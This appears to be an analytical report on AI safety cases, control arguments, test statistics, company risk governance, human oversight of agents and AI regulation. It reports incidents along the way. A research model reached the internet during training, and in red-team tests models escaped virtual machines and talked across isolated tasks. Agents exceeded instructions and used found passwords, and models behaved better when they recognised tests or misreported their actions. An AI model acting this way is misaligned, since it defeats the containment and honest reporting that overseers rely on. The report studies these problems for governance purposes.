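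Deference means relying on AI advisers that judge the agent to be safe. The company has to show that the advisers' judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, perhaps by checking them on questions that people can answer independently. It also needs a trustworthiness argument to show that the advisers give their honest best judgement, so a company that cannot make such an argument for its agent does not avoid the need for one by consulting another AI.

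Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types in this order as AI becomes more capable. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on practicality, strength, and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks. The best overall were monitoring, testbeds, and externalised reasoning, where the model reasons in text that people can read, though externalised reasoning has since become less dependable.

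A company can use different arguments for different parts of its system, but it then has to consider the parts together. For example, an agent that knows where the weights are but can't send files could tell their location to an agent that can, and together they could leak the weights even though neither could alone.

### What 2,400 clean tests can prove

Testing is the most familiar evidence for a control argument. If the safeguards fail exactly once in 800 attempts, each test has a 99.875% chance of showing no failure. The chance that *n* independent tests all show none is 0.99875<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, the company needs enough tests to bring this down to 5%:

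0.99875<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99875 ≈ 2,395

If the company runs about 2,400 tests without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 800. If its plan allows one failure, it needs about 3,800 tests for the same confidence in that limit.

The safeguards have to be much better than the target to pass reliably. Safeguards that fail once in 1,600 attempts, half as often as the limit allows, would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,400 tests. To have a 90% chance of no failures, they would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 23,000. A company in a hurry may be tempted to adjust a filter slightly and rerun the tests until the safeguards pass. Safeguards that fail once in 800 attempts would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten runs, so a reviewer should ask to see every run.

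The tests must also be independent. Suppose the testers write 24 attack scripts and reword each one 100 times. If the rewording makes no difference to whether an attack works, they have effectively run only 24 tests. Even if the system passes them all, the tests rule out only failure rates above about 12%, nearly a hundred times the target.

The calculation also doesn't help if the tests differ from real use. Suppose 1% of real attempts use a trick that the testers never thought of, and it works half the time. The safeguards then fail in at least 0.5% of real attempts, four times the limit, while the test record stays perfect. Another 100,000 tests of the same sort would not reveal the problem. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them causes the same problem, and is harder to catch because the tests must also look real to the model.

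No realistic amount of testing can show that the worst accidents are rare enough. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours, about 340,000 years, without such a failure. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, confirming the 1 in 10 million target would take 30 million years of accident-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot provide assurance this strong. Engineers also have to understand how the critical parts work internally so they can explain why the failures will not happen.

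Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can analyse, such as the short program that corrected unsafe orders in the reservoir example. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should have done the reverse. Of the four argument types, they prefer control to trustworthiness. Their advice suits a machine with a narrow job better than a coding agent, because a simple guard can block a network connection but cannot recognise every piece of harmful code.

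### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Earlier work on AI safety cases mostly dealt with model release. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation for training runs, ideally amounting to a full safety case. The company's two worst containment failures that summer and autumn involved unreleased models, so a case written only for release would have come too late to prevent them.

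*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation should cover. To prevent misaligned behaviour, OpenAI reviews its training data and uses agents to find and repair training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating. It also tracks whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. For containment, it asks for several layers of protection, continual red teaming, and tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in evaluations and in internal use. For monitoring, it asks for systems that catch nearly all known kinds of misalignment. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert by a set deadline, the run pauses automatically.

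Under the operational rules, a team member who did not write the safety case checks its argument for flaws and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause all affected runs at once if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

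After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to look for the root cause, for example by removing one element of the training at a time to see whether the behaviour still appears. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

Many of these rules are specific enough to test against past events. The automatic pause would probably not have stopped the job that reached the internet on 20 September any sooner, because somebody answered that alert within minutes and the job kept running. A deadline for either stopping the run or explaining why it is safe to continue would deal with that delay better than a deadline for answering the alert.

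OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft manufacturer can analyse a wing's design before anybody flies the plane, whereas a training run creates the abilities that its safety case has to cover. The developer therefore has to forecast those abilities and update the case during the run. OpenAI is right to admit this difficulty, which also means that a run should stop when the model turns out more capable than forecast, even if every safeguard is working as planned.

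### The critique from safety engineers

Some safety assurance specialists think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justify safety cases partly by their use in other industries, starting with British nuclear power in 1965. That justification fails if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

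Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers consider safety cases too late. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy, and have tended to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions during development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, those decisions include which data to train on and whether to choose an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's guidelines, published about six months later, partly address this objection by covering training, but developers make many of these choices before a reinforcement learning run.

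The second weakness they identify is missing arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Readers have to guess why the tests are sufficient, and critics have no stated reasoning to attack. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can degenerate into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already decided to do.

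Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to the proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn parts of safety cases into hard rules where possible. They argue that safety cases exist to give developers flexibility, but a regulator can require every developer to be able to halt a model within a minute and still let each one argue the rest of its safety case in its own way.

British safety regulation also requires developers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company can stop adding safeguards only when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing an average of $5 million of harm a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company might well have to buy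 it, even if it had already met its risk tolerance.

Feakins and colleagues hope that ALARP can help with existential risk, where the harm is so large that even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. This is doubtful because, if people treat human extinction as infinitely bad, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate. The rule then never allows the company to stop reducing the risk, so someone still has to choose how much risk to tolerate.

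The safety case methods of older industries may not be enough for AGI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the environment in which they will assure its safety. They usually consider intended use rather than attacks. This approach is difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent that can write new tools, work on other people's computers and take instructions from millions of strangers. If the developer leaves the agent's tools outside the boundary, nobody examines what the agent could do with them, but if it includes every website the agent might visit, it has to account for things it cannot control. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in older industries, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners consider them effective.

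### Publishing the risk instead

A more radical criticism is that developers should not write arguments for safety at all. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to believe it. One alternative is a risk report, in which the developer estimates how dangerous its models are and sets out the evidence on both sides, without having to conclude that they are safe enough.

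Anthropic has tried both approaches. Its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Later that year it published a pilot report in which it judged the risk of its models sabotaging its work to be very low but not negligible. Some form of risk reporting may also become US federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Democrat and one Republican, includes reports on models and on the risks of internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

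The case for risk reports is strongest where a convincing safety case is impossible, because a company can publish its estimate of the risk, say 2%, without claiming that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work would then continue "with a stamp of approval", and regulators could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

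A developer can disclose a 2% chance of catastrophe in a risk report and still release the model, whereas with a safety case it must first persuade someone that the model is safe enough. Risk reports also depend on the same immature methods of estimating risk as safety cases, which Westover accepts are a problem for any approach. Feakins and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from how AI researchers have used safety cases, since a good one should itself be built on evidence about risk gathered throughout development.

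A company could reasonably publish a risk report at regular intervals and write a safety case whenever it wants to take a potentially dangerous step. If the evidence in the report is too weak to support a safety case, the company should not take the step. This works only if the company states its risk tolerance in advance, because otherwise it can call any level of risk in the report acceptable.

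### Who should challenge the case

Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft shows what can happen when nobody seriously tries to prove a safety case wrong. Fourteen people died when the plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. It had a safety case, but the people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to make people look for ways a system could fail.

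Clymer and colleagues adapt this idea by proposing that the developer write a safety case and independent experts write a risk case against it. A regulator would decide after hearing both, as in a trial. They suggest that regulators fund the experts, so that at least as much skilled effort goes into arguing against the system as into defending it. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The objection is weaker than it seems, because the proposal's main benefit for AI is that someone other than the developer writes the risk case.

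OpenAI's dissent report is a version that takes less time and effort, because the colleague who writes it already knows the system and can begin at once. But that colleague is likely to share the training team's assumptions and has the same employer. The arrangement also depends on employees feeling free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had just dismissed them and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had helped to lead the company's safety case programme. Accounts of the dismissals differ, but whatever the reason for them, an employee who fears the same treatment is unlikely to write a harsh dissent report.

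Outside challengers are freer to criticise, but they depend on the developer for access and information. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that they cannot currently confirm that the system they examined is the one the company uses, or that the records they received are complete. Software makers can address the first problem with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. A developer could give challengers a hash of the model and filters it tested, and let them check it against the system in use. OpenAI's tamper-proof records could help with completeness if challengers can search them directly, instead of receiving a selection from the team whose case they are reviewing.

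## Responsibilities inside companies

Finding a flaw in a safety case can prevent harm only if someone has to answer the objection and someone has the power to stop the work. When a research model at OpenAI reached the internet on 20 September 2026, the job kept running for more than two hours after someone began investigating. A framework must therefore specify who owns each risk, who can stop a training run or a release, who challenges that decision, who audits the process, and what the company reports to the board.

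### One release decision

Banks commonly divide these duties into three "lines". The managers of an activity are responsible for its risks, a separate risk team challenges how they handle those risks, and internal auditors check that both groups do their jobs.

Suppose an AI company wants to launch a new coding agent. The company allows an agent to exceed its instructions in at most 2% of test tasks, but the new one does so in 3%. The head of the coding product owns this risk. She has to lower the rate or explain why it is acceptable, and she can't hand the problem to the safety team, which controls neither the training nor the launch date. After more training lowers the rate to 2.2%, she argues that this is close enough because most of the remaining cases are harmless, such as tidying a folder the user didn't mention.

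The risk team reads the same cases and disagrees. In one case out of twenty, the agent used a password it had found in a file, and the chief risk officer recommends a delay. A risk officer with a veto can stop the launch, but if the officer can only advise, the chief executive can launch anyway without having to tell anyone else. A compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the risk officer, but only in writing and with a copy to the board.

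Internal auditors check whether the testers ran every test, whether anyone left out bad results, and whether the company waited for the approvals it requires. They do not decide whether 2.2% is safe. Schuett and colleagues say the audit team should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Otherwise, the auditors might have to criticise the person who sets their pay.

The board's risk committee needs to see the limit, the result and the risk officer's objection. A slide with only "2.2%, launch on schedule" would hide the disagreement. Directors cannot re-examine every release, so the framework should list which matters must go to them, such as any launch above a limit, any overruled objection, and any incident that affects outsiders.

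OpenAI's arrangements partly resemble this. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the company's leaders decide, and the board can review and reverse their decisions. For training runs, the September 2026 guidelines give several senior leaders a veto each. These vetoes add less protection than they seem to if the leaders all rely on the same summary, because they could all miss the same problem. The chief scientist holds one of the vetoes but is also responsible for research progress, and so has a reason not to use it.

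### What experts wanted in 2023

When GovAI ran its survey in spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any AGI developer had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. They chose organisations, and then individuals, that they considered expert, and 55.4% of those invited replied. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 at universities and 13 in civil society. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey.

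The average rating across the 50 practices was 1.39 on the scale from −2 to 2. Risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities came top, at 1.9 each. Notifying other developers came last, just below holding back models much more capable than any existing one (0.6) and letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release (0.7). Some of the practices have since become common or compulsory:

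| Practice | Average rating in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Leading developers do it, and OpenAI's thresholds depend on it |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 1.8 | OpenAI has outsiders test its most capable models |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.7 | California requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents to the state |
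| Pausing training if dangerous abilities appear | 1.6 | OpenAI paused some work in 2026, while Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause |
| Board risk committee, chief risk officer | 1.4 each | OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security, and Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Treating internal use like public release | 1.0 | OpenAI reviews models before employees use them |
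| Telling a state authority before release | 0.9 | OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration that it would delay Astra |
| Letting rival researchers examine a model before release | 0.7 | Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released |

The OpenAI framework written for the Californian and European rules covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. Third-party audits may soon go further. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

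Testing is more widespread than practices that let someone else stop or delay a model. Company staff gave higher ratings overall in 2023 but rated two of these practices lower. They rated pausing at 1.4, compared with 1.9 among other respondents, and telling a state authority at 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew of, and that those who replied may not represent those who didn't. They mainly invited specialists in AGI safety and governance, rather than safety managers from aviation or nuclear power. Respondents did not give reasons for their ratings, and the statements did not specify when a practice should begin. About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, which Schuett and colleagues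 attribute partly to their own wording.

The short statements could also hide disagreements. Two respondents might both want developers to pause when they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" but disagree about whether OpenAI's partial pause over Astra was enough.

### Ideas from a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a more detailed design. It covers a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, but does not recommend doing so. Drawing on expert interviews, it proposes seven features: rules for passing information upwards, pause protocols, a board with binding powers, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a project to verify international agreements, and a plan for automated research.

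Any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run. A designated person would carry out the order. This role would rotate, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the halt would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. A credible threat would then go to the board within several more hours. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the line pull a cord to stop production.

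Restarting would be much harder, because the technical team would have to present a safety case and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The same requirement would apply before a new model's training began, after its initial training, before staff used it, and before it received additional access.

It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because restarting by mistake may be irreversible, while a false alarm usually wastes only time. If a training run costs $2 million a day, a false alarm that stops it for an hour costs about $83,000, and fifty in a year would cost about $4.2 million. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt. The project could instead let staff request a pause, which would then be reviewed quickly, but that would be risky if control could be lost within minutes.

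Technical teams would report to the board, the auditors and the risk monitors at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for pausing, to give the board some warning. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

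Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a procedure modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US nuclear safety regulator. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the employee can appeal. In the AGI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. This goes further than OpenAI's dissent report, because any employee could start the process and the panel would have to reach a decision.

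Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate risk from those who decide what to do about it. The US National Research Council warned in a 1983 report that combining the two tasks can distort the estimates, because managing risk involves value judgements. However, the council did not recommend separate staff, because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the two groups meet weekly.

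A private company could adopt most of this without any new law, including the power to halt, the reporting rules, the dissent panel, the auditors and the separate risk team. Its board could also limit what AI systems may do in the company's own research, and require closer supervision as those systems speed up the research. The geopolitics division and treaty verification are jobs for governments.

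The board is the hardest part for a company to copy. Congress would give the project's board its powers by law, and the board's members would be experts on catastrophic AI risks. A company's directors are usually chosen by shareholders or founders, who can replace them. A company could require qualified directors and a supermajority vote for restarts, but it could later drop both requirements. The project would also have no American competitors, whereas a company's board has to consider what its rivals will do during a pause.

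### Pauses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI's rules for stopping a run became much clearer in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. This is a good rule because work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

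The incident of 20 September shows how much depends on carrying out the rule. Monitors detected the model's internet access within 15 minutes. Under the August rule, the job should have stopped about half an hour later unless staff had dismissed the alert, but it ran for another hour and three-quarters. A job can overrun like this because the rule does not cover it, staff misjudge the alert, or nobody acts in time. An internal auditor would have to find out which happened, since each problem needs a different remedy.

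A board deciding whether to resume training should ask for a description of the repairs and a test in which the company's strongest models attack the repaired system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a test of this kind on the company's own containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

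OpenAI told Axios that it introduced its new safety measures partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and that it was raising its standards generally because its models were becoming more capable. Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, Anthropic would rarely have to act on a promise to pause. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others pressed ahead could make the world less safe. That is a reason to seek a joint pause, but without the promise, Anthropic's board has no fixed rule to enforce if the guardrails fail.

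The clearest use of a veto in 2026 came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One covered staying within the scope the user had authorised, and the other covered reporting the actions it had taken. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October.

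This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a product at OpenAI even when its launch is close. But it is only one case, and the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor within two months. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also an incomplete standard. It keeps the failure rate from rising with each release, but if customers give the new model twice as many tasks, the same rate produces twice as many failures.

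### Resignations

Some employees decided they could do more by leaving. In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports reported that month.

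OpenAI told Robinson that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Anthropic had already said in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. His two judgments are compatible, since a company can have safe products today while working towards a dangerous one.

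*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists employee departures among the events that preceded a more cautious turn at OpenAI, where chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. The resignations got attention, but a resignation also removes a critic from the company and gives outsiders little evidence they can check.

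A dissent panel might have kept some of these critics at their companies. It could decide whether a test was adequate or a safety report left something out, but it could not settle Coxon's larger complaint about how two whole companies were behaving. That kind of objection should go to the board. A framework could require the board's risk committee to interview anyone who leaves a senior safety job, without managers in the room. The same should apply to people the company dismisses, such as the three researchers who published an open letter in October.

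### Companies that deploy agents

A hospital or bank that uses somebody else's model cannot stop the model's training, but it decides what the model can do on its own systems. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by IBM staff, uses a hospital's diagnostic agent as an example. The hospital first lists everything the agent can do and links each ability to a risk. An agent that reads patient records, for instance, might reveal somebody's identity in a summary.

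The hospital then limits each ability. The agent can read records but cannot change them or issue prescriptions, and it can connect only to approved medical databases. A clinician must approve any change of treatment it recommends. Software checks each request against the rules and blocks access to the records of patients who are not assigned to the clinician using the agent. If the agent starts searching the whole database, the software stops it and flags the search for review.

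These checks work only if the hospital can tell who is acting. If the agent logs in with a doctor's password and opens 4,000 records overnight, the log will show that the doctor opened them. The agent should instead have its own identity, with proof that it is acting for that doctor. Its credentials should expire when the task ends, and it should not be able to pass them to another agent. This is especially important when agents create helpers that exist for only a few minutes.

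Each agent also needs a named owner, an employee who approves its permissions, reviews its record and can switch it off. If the owner changes jobs, somebody else has to take over or the agent should stop. The owner also has to consider how the agent interacts with other agents. Khan and colleagues list a risk in which a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent together unintentionally authorise a prescription without the required oversight.

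Permissions should cover only the current task, so that an agent summarising one patient's history does not also have access to the next patient's. The hospital should also save its data before the agent changes anything, and group related changes so that staff can reverse them together. Restoring a record cannot undo a dose the patient has already taken, so staff need to approve irreversible actions in advance. The stop switch should run on a system the agent cannot alter.

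Staff need training to use these controls. They should know what the agent is allowed to do, learn to recognise its typical mistakes, and practise stopping it. People who see hundreds of approval requests tend to start accepting them without reading them. Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. Training should therefore cover when to interrupt an agent as well as how to answer its requests.

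### When a human in the loop supervises nothing

Many organisations promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in an automated decision. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that such promises often confuse control with oversight. Control operates before or during an action and can prevent a failure. Oversight mostly means setting policy or reviewing actions afterwards, so that people can find failures, repair the damage and prevent them from happening again. Giving a hospital's AI agent read-only access is control. Reviewing the agent's log each month is oversight, because the review may lead to better rules but happens too late to prevent the errors it finds.

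Some oversight happens in real time, when a person watches the system and intervenes. For this to work, the person has to understand what the system is doing, notice a problem before it causes harm, and have the power to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the person's approval of the system's decisions is only a formality.

Suppose an agent sends one reviewer 400 code changes in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the reviewer needs five minutes to understand a change, they can properly examine 96 and have to accept the other 304 unread. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for such cases, which multiplies the share of cases the supervision covers, the share of failures it detects and the share it can fix. If the reviewer spots 70% of the harmful changes they examine, and the company can fix 90% of those:

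share of harmful changes dealt with = 0.24 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 15%

The company's records would still show a human decision on every change. The company could restrict the agent so that only 80 changes a day need approval, which would give the reviewer six minutes for each.

Manheim and Homewood doubt that even a careful reviewer can supervise code changes in complex systems as they happen, because the developers themselves often do not understand the effects. They are right about the full effects of a change, but a reviewer can sometimes answer a narrower question. For example, a reviewer who does not understand the whole program can still refuse a change that disables a safety test.

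They also want organisations to record, for each method of supervision, which risk it addresses, what the supervisor does, what the method depends on, how it could fail and when somebody will review it. This record helps when circumstances change. For instance, a self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, and that safeguard disappears if the owner sends the car to collect children from school.

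Manheim and Homewood accept that for some systems no existing method of supervision is good enough. In that case, the deployer can narrow the agent's job until somebody can supervise it properly, or not use the agent for that job.

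## What regulators need

A hospital can refuse to use an agent that nobody can supervise. The public has no such choice about a model that escapes from its developer during training, so somebody has to check developers on the public's behalf. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps that stop British authorities from doing this:

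1. no definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds;
2. no legal power to get access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use;
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
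9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The UK has the AI Security Institute, which has tested models since 2023 and has a strong international reputation. But the institute is not a regulator, and it depends on companies' consent. The committee points out that the institute therefore has no guarantee of early access to a new model or of being told about an incident. A company also does not have to act when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own.

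### What California and the European Union already require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act contains the binding duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet them. Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to satisfy the Act by other means. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the Code's Safety and Security chapter measure by measure. Signatories identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios for them, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must keep the model off the market or withdraw it until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

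| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Confirm it at least two weeks before release, send it unredacted to the AI Office within five business days, and review it every 12 months |
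| Each new model | Publish a transparency report by the day of release | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Assess risks throughout the model's life |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
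| Who gets the information | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly the AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine in California equals 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, whereas the EU's 3% of turnover would be $600 million. California's attorney general can add up penalties for several violations, but the law probably works more through embarrassment than through fines. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began.

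*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose what they are doing. Public bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better laws. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks.

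So far, California relies more on trust than on verification. Large developers must disclose how much outsiders took part in their assessments, but they do not have to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The Carnegie study concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. It also treats some basic choices as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

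### A limit written into law

Both laws do the least to close the first gap on the committee's list. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standard and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Code set their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk.

The AI Office gets the complete European framework and can dispute a criterion that looks too lax, but a Californian official who thinks a company's threshold is reckless has no obvious way to change it as long as the company follows it. The Commons committee would go further than either, because it thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts.

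### Access, and enough time to use it

A regulator also needs information that the company did not select. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and their access can include the source code. SB 53 gives Californian officials no such right, and the British institute has to ask companies for access.

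How much an assessor can discover depends on the kind of access they have. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can find out that it will help with a cyberattack, but not whether it was hiding an ability, whether an earlier version behaved worse, or whether the company's monitors would have caught the behavior. For that they need the model's raw reasoning, saved copies from different stages of training, and the monitoring records.

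Regulators also need time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Code, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models scheme against their developers, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long. Honest assessors will sometimes decline, and a law has to specify what happens when they do. If the developer can release the model anyway, it benefits from giving assessors less time.

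### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Most outside testing has taken place through external interfaces shortly before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the purpose of external testing as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them. Such tests reveal little about how a company uses its models internally. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents.

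OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
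| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |

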